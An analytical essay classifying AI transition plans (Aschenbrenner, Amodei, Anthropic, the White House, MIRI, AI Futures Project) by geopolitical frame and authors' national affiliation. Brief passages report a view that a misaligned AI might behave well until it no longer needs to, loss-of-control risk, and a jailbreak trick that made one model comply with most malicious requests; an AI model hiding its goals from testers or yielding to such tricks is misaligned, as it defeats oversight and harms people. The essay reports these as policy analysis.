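# Authors' nationality and the geopolitical framing of AI transition plans

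## Transition plans, national affiliation and the ways a plan can frame the problem

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In recent years, companies, research groups and individual researchers have published proposals for getting the world safely through its arrival. Some proposals describe a contest that democracies must win against China, while others describe a danger or an opportunity that all countries share. This framing often seems to vary with the author's country.

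Two statements from 2026 show the contrast. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay published on 14 May by the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, opens its summary with "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." Two months later, China's president told a conference in Shanghai that AI ought not to be "a solo performance by a single country, but a symphony of international cooperation" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Xi also welcomed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai whose founding agreement 29 countries had signed, as Li (2026) reported in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford round-table on the speech, the editors described the conference as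 Beijing's chance to pitch an alternative model while American labs were stressing the risks of China's rise.

The two statements are hard to compare directly, though. Anthropic is a company writing mainly for American policymakers about systems it expects by 2028. Xi is a head of state who was addressing foreign delegations, and he spoke of thinking machines and loss of control but never of superintelligence. The contrast could come from differences in their countries, their institutions, their audiences or the kind of text they produced.

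### Transition plans and national AI strategies

A transition plan is a published proposal for how states, companies or humanity should act as AI reaches and passes human ability. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the American nonprofit AI Futures Project, is a clear example. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. It was not a transition plan, because it forecast what would happen rather than proposing what to do.

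In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Parikh suggests that a good plan should achieve three things. Developers should build powerful systems that are not badly misaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and that users cannot easily use to cause a catastrophe. States should get through the intelligence explosion without a nuclear war and without any of them coming close to seizing power. People should make irreversible decisions carefully. Few published plans cover all of this, but a text that addresses none of it is not a transition plan.

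Unlike a transition plan, a national AI strategy usually addresses how the country can gain from AI and protect its citizens from harms that are already apparent. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) dates the first such strategies to 2017 and treats them as documents in which a state sets priorities, allocates resources and signals who it expects to benefit. By 2025 more than 60 countries had published one, according to *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025). The elements coded in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) include becoming an AI leader, attracting AI businesses, training more graduate students, building national databases and anticipating changes in the labour market.

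Canada's latest strategy is typical. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) promises to raise business adoption of AI from 12% to 60% by 2034, create up to 90,000 jobs and work placements for young people by 2031, and build a world-leading supercomputer under Canadian control. It also reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. It treats this as evidence of low public trust, which it considers, along with low AI literacy, the main obstacle to adoption. A transition plan would start with whether those Canadians are right.

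Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, read the official AI documents of the European Union and eleven countries, including the United States, China, India, Japan and Britain. They found that none of the documents addressed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with general abilities at or beyond the human level. They used a convenience sample of countries whose documents were freely available online, and it stops in spring 2025, so governments may have addressed it since. Still, the finding suggests that the United States has more transition plans than other countries because of work outside government, by companies, nonprofits and, in one famous case, a hedge fund manager.

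It seems clear that there is a surplus of American plans, although nobody has counted them properly. Parikh knew of two public efforts to think through a governance regime over many steps, by the AI Futures Project and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), both Californian groups. Some people in Europe want a plan of this kind. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* proposes a team to outline a European strategy for a possible AGI era, which suggests that Europe did not yet have one.

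Anthropic's essay is about beating China, while Canada's strategy is about small businesses and literacy training. Nationality may not explain this difference, because the two texts differ in type of document as well as country. Canada's strategy might look quite ordinary next to the US government's own AI documents. A fairer test compares governments with governments and think tanks with think tanks. However, this leaves few transition plans from outside the United States to compare, and the people who write them are probably not typical of their compatriots.

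### What an author's nationality can mean

"Nationality" conflates at least five facts about an author: birthplace, citizenship, country of residence, the country where the author's employer is based, and the government, if any, that the author serves. For Xi, the country is China in all five cases. For an essay published under a company's name, as Anthropic's is, only the employer's country can be identified.

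They come apart in the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, the author of *Situational Awareness*, the best-known American argument for staying ahead of China on the way to superintelligence. He was born in Germany to two doctors, according to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*. He entered Columbia University in New York at 15, worked at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024, self-published the 165-page text that June and launched an American hedge fund at about the same time. By birth he is German. By residence and employment he is American, and his loyalties are on record too: he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, that he felt a duty "to our country, to the national security of the United States". (Patel lived in India until the age of eight or nine and received permanent residence in the United States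 only a few months before turning 21. So two immigrants gave this very American argument one of its first long airings.)

One case cannot show how often the meanings of nationality diverge, but it does show that each implies a different explanation of how authors frame AI. If birth or upbringing shapes the framing, Aschenbrenner should sound at least a little like a German author. If residence, employer or the hope of persuading officials in Washington shapes it, he should sound like his American colleagues, and he does. Upbringing might still have an indirect effect, through what an author is able to know. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he could follow the German debate by reading German newspapers, but that the state of mind of an ordinary Chinese person, or of the Chinese elite, was impenetrable to him, which he found worrying.

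National affiliation is the country an author is tied to by citizenship, by residence, or by where the employer or government they write for is based. Birthplace alone does not count. In practice, readers have to rely mostly on the employer's location, because that is what authors print on their papers. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, gives London addresses at two organisations, ControlAI and Conjecture, but does not list its authors' citizenship. Hardly any other papers in the field do either.

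### Four frames

A frame is an author's account of what kind of problem AI poses. A reader can identify it by asking what the author sees as the main danger, what would count as success, and which instruments the author proposes. The answers in published plans fall into four groups.

| Frame | Main danger | Success | Typical instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | A rival state takes the lead | Staying ahead | Export controls, faster building and adoption at home, tighter security at AI companies |
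| Lead-then-negotiate | A rival's lead, or a scramble between equals in which nobody has time for safety | An agreement on safety, won from a position of strength | The same controls at first, then pressure and offers to the rival |
| Shared-problem | Something that threatens every country, such as loss of control over AI | Common rules or common restraint | Limits on AI development, verification, international institutions |
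| Access | Exclusion from AI | A fair share of the benefits and of the decisions | Training, shared computing power, open models, seats in international bodies |

Compute is the computing power, chiefly advanced chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. American companies design the most capable chips, so Washington can withhold them. Export controls legally limit the sale of such chips, and the equipment for making them, to other countries, here chiefly China. They cover sales but not remote use, so a Chinese company can still train its models on restricted chips in a data centre in Southeast Asia, as Anthropic complains. Verification is how parties that distrust each other check that an agreement is being kept. In Parikh's sketch of an international regime, inspectors visit computing facilities and monitor training runs.

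Others have divided the field differently. Parikh distinguishes five types of plan: one power dominates, everyone pauses, societies harden their defences, states agree on standards, or states build the technology together. Dominance covers the race and lead-then-negotiate frames. Pausing, common standards and joint development are versions of the shared-problem frame, and hardened defences could go with almost any of the four frames. Amadori and colleagues sort experts by their predictions into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence can overpower everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of it and probably dies out. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but leaves states and economies standing. Neither scheme has a category for authors whose main fear is being left out, a serious gap when comparing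 Americans with authors from the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East).

The doctrines are useful for a different reason. Believers in dominance and believers in extinction largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. They part over whether its developers will learn to control a superintelligence in time. Someone who thinks they will has good reason to care who gets there first. Someone who thinks they won't should expect an American victory and a Chinese one to end in much the same way, and will want both sides to stop. A government that expects only replacement has little reason to write a transition plan at all and every reason to write a strategy like Canada's. So a belief about the technology can push an author into a frame with no help from nationality, and any test of nationality has to reckon with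 that. (ControlAI campaigns against the development of superintelligence, so its staff are not neutral cartographers. On this point the map seems right anyway.)

Authors also combine frames. Parikh points out that states could pause first and agree on standards later, or develop AI jointly inside a dominant coalition. Amadori and colleagues describe believers in dominance who want a coalition of democracies to win and then press other countries into a non-proliferation regime, a position nearly identical to the lead-then-negotiate frame.

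A plan's vocabulary is a poor guide to how it frames the problem. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 for descriptions of AI as a competition, from "arms race" to "battle for talent". Its researchers then had to code separately whether each writer used the image to motivate a change, explain the world or criticise the image itself. Counting the word "race" alone would have grouped the critics with the enthusiasts. Anthropic objects to the word because it suggests a finish line, but does so in an essay about how to stay ahead. The Canadian government writes that nations leading in AI will shape the balance of power, but goes on to propose literacy training.

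A better rule is to classify a plan by what its author asks others to do. The dominant frame is the one that most of the requests and pledges serve. If they divide evenly, the frame that fits the author's description of success is dominant. A plan counts as lead-then-negotiate only if its author asks for an agreement; saying that talks would be welcome is not enough. The plan's addressee does not matter. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* presents *AI 2040* as advice to the United States, but *AI 2040* is a shared-problem plan because the advice is to strike an arms control deal with China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues of MIRI, is also a shared-problem plan, since it proposes an agreement to halt dangerous AI development.

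Anthropic asks the US to close the gaps in chip controls, stop Chinese labs from copying American models, and promote exports of American AI, all of which would extend the American lead. The company supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they would go best from a position of strength, but it does not ask for an agreement. The essay therefore counts as a race plan with some elements of lead-then-negotiate, though a reader who gave more weight to the passages on engagement could classify it as lead-then-negotiate instead.

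Xi's speech is harder to classify. Xi warned about loss of control and called for a global governance framework, which fits the shared-problem frame, but he proposed no limit for all countries to observe and no way to verify that they observed it. His concrete pledges were 5,000 training places for developing countries, AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Under the rule, access is therefore the speech's dominant frame and the shared problem is second.

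## American plans for a democratic lead over China

The case for a democratic lead has five steps. AI that outperforms human experts will arrive within a few years. The country that has it first will be able to dominate the others militarily and economically. An authoritarian government that has it first could use it to make repression permanent. Computing power is scarce, and American and allied companies control the supply of the best chips. Democracies can therefore withhold those chips from China to keep a lead, which would give them time to build the technology carefully and set the rules for its use. Several American authors accept all or most of this argument but disagree about how to win the lead and what to do with it.

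Leopold Aschenbrenner made the full case for a democratic lead over China in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Lawfare reported at the time that he thought artificial general intelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win." Four months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a gentler version of the case in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mainly about the good AI could do. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain, scale up quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries. It would use military superiority as a stick and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot, until the holdouts found it better to stop competing and take the offer. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*,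 the physicist Max Tegmark argued that this strategy went against America's own security interests, and said that others in the same circles privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China".

### Why being first would matter

By "powerful AI", Amodei means a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, which can work alone for days or weeks and which its owner can run in millions of copies, at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that it could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. He gave two main reasons it could come soon: models have improved predictably for a decade as developers added computing power, and AI now writes much of Anthropic's code, so each generation of models speeds up work on the next. This part of the argument has held up.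 As Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that June, models had gone in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead does in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition was about the same size, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligent systems can do decades of weapons research in a few years, a lead of one to three years in AI could produce a gap of that size. Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead could even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors would find submarines and swarms of tiny drones would sabotage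 missiles on the ground. Amodei is less certain, but he doubts that the deterrent would hold and thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it.

The comparison is weakest on manufacturing. The coalition won in 1991 with equipment that factories had already built and soldiers had trained on for years, and even a brilliant drone design has no military use until the drones are mass-produced. Aschenbrenner expects robots to take over factory work too, which would shorten the delay, but he concedes that frictions could slow things down. For related reasons, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first would be decisive.

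The claim about repression is simpler, and perhaps the most persuasive part of the case. Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, which an obedient robot police force would not do. Amodei imagines AI that reads all of a country's electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government. Past dictatorships have ended in coups and revolts, and Aschenbrenner fears that AI could permanently prevent both. China's government already uses facial recognition and biometric data to control the population of Xinjiang, which is evidence that it would use such tools.

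These plans do not require a belief that Americans have better values. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, and trusts democracy because it allows people to correct their mistakes. Amodei ranks democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, in his list of actors who might abuse AI to seize power. The list also includes AI companies, which he admits is awkward for the head of one. He would let democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

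The American magazine Current Affairs accused Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, which is a little unfair given the list. It also complained that he wants to arm democracies in general but in practice is arming the United States under its present government, which the writer considers imperialist. That complaint is harder to answer, because Amodei's safeguards against abuse mostly protect a government's own citizens, and people in other countries would have to rely on American restraint.

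### Chips, secrets and how long denial can work

Making the best AI chips takes machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light and high-bandwidth memory that supplies the chips with data. Chinese firms have no access to the machines and cannot make the memory at scale. Anthropic cites a projection, based on company product plans, that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The companies behind the advantage are in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, so Washington cannot maintain the controls alone.

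Two years earlier, Aschenbrenner had been much less impressed by chip controls. China could already make chips with 7-nanometre technology, a couple of generations behind the best, and he thought this was enough. By his estimate, Huawei's chip was only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He thought the American advantage lay in algorithms, which he credited with at least half of AI progress. A spy could carry these secrets out of a poorly guarded laboratory or explain them in a one-hour call, so his first priority was security at the AI companies.

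Anthropic's essay answers part of this. Aschenbrenner had called it an open question how many 7-nanometre chips China could make, and the Huawei figures suggest that so far it cannot make nearly enough. Anthropic also argues that algorithms are no substitute for compute, because finding better ones takes many experiments that run on chips. That seems right, but someone who steals an algorithm does not need to run the experiments that led to it.

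A common objection to the controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls, and that those programmes have produced little at the cutting edge. Amodei, more cautiously, thinks the controls can slow China by a few years at most, after which it will make its own chips. He would still refuse to sell, because China intends to become self-sufficient either way and imports would help it in the meantime. But the argument from a compute lead depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in 2027 or 2028, a delay of a few years covers the period that matters. If it arrives in the late 2030s, the controls may no longer be holding China back, and China may still resent the United States for imposing them.

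### Spending the lead

Suppose that the controls work and democracies are well ahead. The authors most worried about safety want to use up some of the lead. Aschenbrenner thinks developers may need to pause for perhaps six months in the middle of the transition to superintelligence, or turn a large share of their computing power over to safety research. With a lead of two years they could afford it. With two months they would have no margin, and fear of China would drive them on. Amodei likewise describes the lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. He sees no way to stop the technology altogether, because authoritarian states would carry on and nobody could enforce a halt. (He returned to the question of pacing, or deliberately slowing AI without halting it, later in 2026.)

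The best reason for people who fear loss of control to support a race is that a lead gives a developer time to work on safety. Using that time shrinks the lead. A developer that starts 18 months ahead and spends a year on safety finishes six months ahead. That is not far from the current American lead, which Anthropic puts at "at least several months".

America's leading AI companies compete with each other, so a company that slows down because China is far behind can still lose to an American rival. Amodei recognises this problem and wants to bring companies in democracies under a common legal framework, with industry standards and regulation. The safety argument for a lead depends on such domestic rules at least as much as on export controls, because without them companies would probably use the extra months a lead provides to build more capable models.

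### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic sees the competition as having four fronts: the intelligence of the models, adoption at home, distribution around the world, and political stability during the economic upheaval. The company considers intelligence the most important, since the best models drive the other gains, but thinks a country with slightly worse models could still take the lead by using them faster and selling them more cheaply. It then describes two scenarios for 2028, which depend on what American policymakers do in 2026.

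In Anthropic's first scenario, American policymakers do what the company asks and fund stricter enforcement of the chip controls. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. When an American company releases a model with a major new ability, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the meantime, American security teams use the new models to repair software before hostile hackers can exploit it. Anthropic bases this on Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026. The model helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing would have been the first to use a system that can find and combine software flaws by itself. In this scenario, the lead also attracts allies, customers and researchers, who extend it.

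In the second version, policymakers do nothing or relax the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. Beijing quickly deploys them in the economy and the army, and its hackers gain access to infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Chinese companies fill data centres in poorer countries with older, home-made chips. They can spare these because American chips, bought under licence, smuggled or rented abroad, help meet demand at home. Their models are second-best, but good enough and cheap. Anthropic warns in its introduction to the essay that China might even overtake the United States, but in the scenario itself China does well without ever having the best model.

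According to Anthropic, smuggling is one of two ways China has stayed close to the United States in AI. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. US officials and news reports say that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. Renting computing power in Southeast Asia falls into the same category, although it is legal.

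The other way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A developer asks the stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, which is far cheaper than finding out independently how to produce them. Developers can do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic objects to Chinese labs doing it to American models, through thousands of fraudulent accounts, in breach of the companies' access rules. It quotes a former researcher at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who said that Chinese labs use distillation as a shortcut to avoid building their own data pipelines. The company has an obvious commercial interest in stopping this, but the practice also supports Aschenbrenner's old point about secrets. Chip controls do not prevent a lab from learning from a rival's product. (They may help a little, since distillation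 needs some compute too.)

The figure of 12 to 24 months is hard to assess because Anthropic does not estimate how many months China gains from smuggling, from distillation or from the talent of Chinese researchers, whom Anthropic calls world-class. If most of the gain comes from talent, stopping smuggling and distillation would widen the gap much less than the company hopes. The scenarios also leave out some awkward possibilities. The United States could tighten every control and China could catch up anyway. Or the United States could get its two-year lead, and American companies racing each other could lose control of a model.

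### Would a lead make China more willing to talk?

Anthropic's claim that safety talks with China would go best from a position of strength matters because it allows someone who wants international cooperation to support the race first. The company explains briefly that a lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing and reduce the pressure on American companies and regulators to cut corners. It also presents evidence that Chinese labs need persuading. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In American government testing, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

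Aschenbrenner's fuller argument is that an agreement to hold back superintelligence would fail between equals. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain anything by secretly building a few more. Holding back superintelligence would be more like agreeing to have no warheads at all. If a few months' lead is decisive, a secret project could win everything, and each side would expect the other to start one. Once America has a wide lead, China can no longer win by cheating. Aschenbrenner says America should then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and offer it a share of the peaceful benefits, in return for safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

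This is a good argument about the follower, but it works less well for the leader, which could still break the agreement with little to fear. China would have to trust an American promise of non-interference just when the United States had become able to ignore it. China might also reasonably suspect that safety talks were a way of keeping it behind, since the chip controls would have been doing so for years.

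Aschenbrenner's historical precedent is weaker than he suggests. He says the United States used its lead in nuclear weapons to build the non-proliferation regime, trading help with peaceful nuclear power for promises not to build bombs. But the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, when both countries had large arsenals. The two rivals agreed to keep the weapons from everyone else, though neither had first forced the other to accept second place.

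### Dominance, regulation and deterrence

The American government shares the goal of a lead but gives different reasons for it. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens by saying that the country is in a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence". It describes the benefits of winning as mainly economic and military, and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. Most of the plan is near-term instructions to federal agencies, so it is closer to a national AI strategy than to a transition plan. It tells agencies to find and remove regulations that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI funding. It also calls for faster permits for data centres and power plants.

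The plan is almost as strict on China as Anthropic is. It proposes location checks on advanced chips, new controls on the components of chipmaking machines, and tariffs or other penalties against allies that sell China technology that America will not sell it. It also directs diplomats to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The White House wants to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, to friendly countries so that they do not turn to Chinese suppliers. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, saw this as the main break with the Biden administration, which had concentrated on restricting chips. Policy has been looser than the plan. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of how the 2024 forecasts turned out, Dubach lists the relaxation of export controls as one way Washington departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

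The plan includes safety measures. It funds research into how AI models work, orders tests of whether the most capable models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and requires federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. But the tests are done in partnership with the developers, and officials get no power to stop a release. The White House wants to win, and it does not propose using any of the American lead to proceed more cautiously.

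In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating the most capable models like aircraft, with compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He welcomed a recent executive order from President Trump as a step in this direction but asked for more regulation.

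The same essay makes the entente more like an institution. Members of a democratic coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend each other against hostile uses of AI, and reject AI-powered repression at home. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, and Amodei hopes that the whole world would eventually join. He criticises people who treat AI as an ordinary export, as if the aim were to spread American technology as widely as possible. A month earlier, his company had asked the Trump administration to continue promoting American AI abroad. The two positions are compatible, since the exports could go to coalition members. But the company flatters the administration's policy in its essay, while its chief executive complains in his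 about the attitude behind it. Nationality is unlikely to explain this difference, since both authors are American and share an employer. The company was more likely trying to persuade particular people in Washington.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, from March 2025, starts from the same rivalry but reaches a different conclusion. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect China to sabotage any American project that comes close to a monopoly on superintelligence, and expect America to do the same to China. The attacks might begin with hacking to spoil a training run and, if that failed, escalate to missile strikes on data centres. They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured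 destruction. They want to make it stable, for instance by clarifying how each side would escalate and building data centres far from cities. They also want both powers to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and the United States to make more of its own chips and drones in case China invades Taiwan.

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about sabotage, that is also when China would have the most reason to attack. Aschenbrenner knows this and hopes the offer would prevent an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors would rather that neither side got so close to winning. Their own plan depends on each government knowing how advanced the other's projects are, and a mistake about that could start a war.

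### Classifying the texts

Many of the proposals in these texts, such as Amodei's on taxes and drug approval, could fit any geopolitical frame. The classification below is therefore based only on proposals about relations between countries.

| Text | Main requests concerning other countries | Dominant frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness (June 2024) | Guard AI secrets, build data centres in the US, then offer China a deal | Lead-then-negotiate | Race |
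| *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) | Form an entente, deny chips, offer benefits to those who stop competing | Race | Lead-then-negotiate |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) | Deter any bid for monopoly, keep AI from terrorists, make chips at home | Shared-problem | Race |
| *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), White House | Export American AI, tighten controls, counter Chinese influence | Race | None |
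| *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei | Deny chips, arm democracies, create a taboo against AI-powered repression | Race | Shared-problem |
| *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic | Close gaps in controls, stop distillation, export American AI | Race | Lead-then-negotiate |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei | Form a coalition with common safety rules, open to those who accept them | Lead-then-negotiate | Race |

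Aschenbrenner is the harshest of these writers on China, yet he asks for an agreement with it. Anthropic professes deep respect for the Chinese people but does not ask for one. Amodei's two 2026 essays also differ on seeking an agreement. In January he was generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI and thought global restraint had some chance only on biological weapons. By June he wanted a safety arrangement that any country could join. The June plan is a borderline case, because he never proposes talks with Beijing and China could join only on terms written by its rivals. The entente of 2024 also ended in a bargain, but the bargain was about giving up the competition rather than about safety, so it counts as a race plan.

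*Superintelligence Strategy* is the hardest to classify. Two of its three parts, deterrence and keeping AI from terrorists, aim at restraint by every major power. That puts it in the shared-problem frame, even though the restraint comes from threats instead of a treaty. A reader who thinks common restraint requires consent would call it a race plan. Either way, the seven texts by authors working for American institutions do not all use the same frame, and only the government's text keeps entirely to one.

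## American plans for slowing AI by agreement with China

A national lead in AI is worth having only if the leading country can control what it builds. Several American groups think nobody can do that yet, so the first country to build superintelligence would lose control of it, and its rival would lose too. The AI Futures Project thinks success would also be dangerous. If a company did control its systems, a tiny group of people, or possibly one person, would command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. It is doubtful that this would be a victory for the United States rather than just for whoever ran the company.

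Amodei and Aschenbrenner also worry about control, but they expect a lead to give enough time to solve the problem. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long a solution takes. Even in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is only 12 to 24 months. Eli Lifland, who wrote AI 2040 with five others, said in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo said in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a decade of purely human research would probably not be enough. Anyone who expects the work to take longer than the longest plausible lead needs China to slow down too, whatever they think of its government.

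Kokotajlo is pessimistic mainly because the worst failures may stay hidden. A clever system with the wrong goals would have reason to behave well until it no longer needed to, so developers could not simply test it, find the fault and fix it. He also expects several changes of method on the way to superintelligence, any of which could force developers to stop and redo earlier work. These are good reasons to expect delays, but they are not enough to estimate how many years the delays would last.

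Scher and colleagues, the four MIRI researchers who drafted an international agreement, put more weight on the size of the risk. Many experts think there is around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and regulators of nuclear power and other hazardous industries act on risks hundreds of times less likely. The same paper notes that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. He still favoured a race, because he thought other countries would carry on regardless. He and MIRI disagree more about whether a common halt is possible than about the danger.

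### MIRI's agreement to halt development

MIRI's draft, from November 2025, is the strictest of the American proposals. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states as the first members of an executive council, which could admit others later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two powers paused, another country would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. They therefore want the rules to bind every country, and they expect the two powers to have enough influence to bring nearly all of them in.

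The central rule limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single steps of arithmetic). Coalition members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP with approval and under monitoring, and smaller runs freely. The limit is low enough that it would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and they expect negotiators to adjust it.

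To enforce the ceiling, intelligence and police agencies would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and move them into monitored sites. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside those sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is so small because even 16 chips could eventually reach the restricted levels of training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. At half that speed, 16 of them would need roughly two weeks to reach the lower threshold and roughly four years to reach the banned level.

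People could keep using existing AI models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as software for self-driving cars. Inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for ending it, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a globally monitored project to carry on the work.

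The most controversial part is a ban on research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The reason is that better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, after five years a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that would have taken 243 times as much computation at the start. Eventually people could train dangerous models on ordinary computers, and no government could monitor every computer. Coalition members would check on one another's compliance with the ban through whistleblowers, spies and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

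If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with export controls and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They answer the concern about abuse by arguing that the present course is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They also concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

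### Plan A, and Plan B if talks fail

The AI Futures Project wants to slow AI development but not stop it for decades. Thomas Larsen, who led the work on AI 2040, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that superintelligence should arrive over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The group calls its proposal Plan A. In the scenario, the American president proposes a deal to China in 2029, and China accepts. Both governments are worried about unemployment and rogue AI, and Beijing also fears what America might do to it with superintelligence.

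Hamamoto (2026) explains in *What Is AI 2040?*, a detailed guide to the scenario, that the first year of the agreement is deliberately crude. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, each side inspects the other's sites, and all new training stops. When research resumes in 2030, developers must publish nearly all of it, though customers' conversations with AI stay private. Publication lets outsiders spot unsafe methods or hidden loyalties in a model, and helps dozens of companies in many countries catch up. By 2035 the best systems match top human experts in every field, and developers pause again to work on alignment. In 2040 they begin to advance carefully to superintelligence.

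A serious weakness of this kind of slowdown is that companies keep building data centres while it lasts, so if the deal collapsed, the race that followed would run on far more computing power. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that this matters little to someone who already thinks a race is almost certain to end in extinction. For someone who puts the risk at 10% and doubts that AI research would have sped up much without the extra chips, the deal could make things considerably worse.

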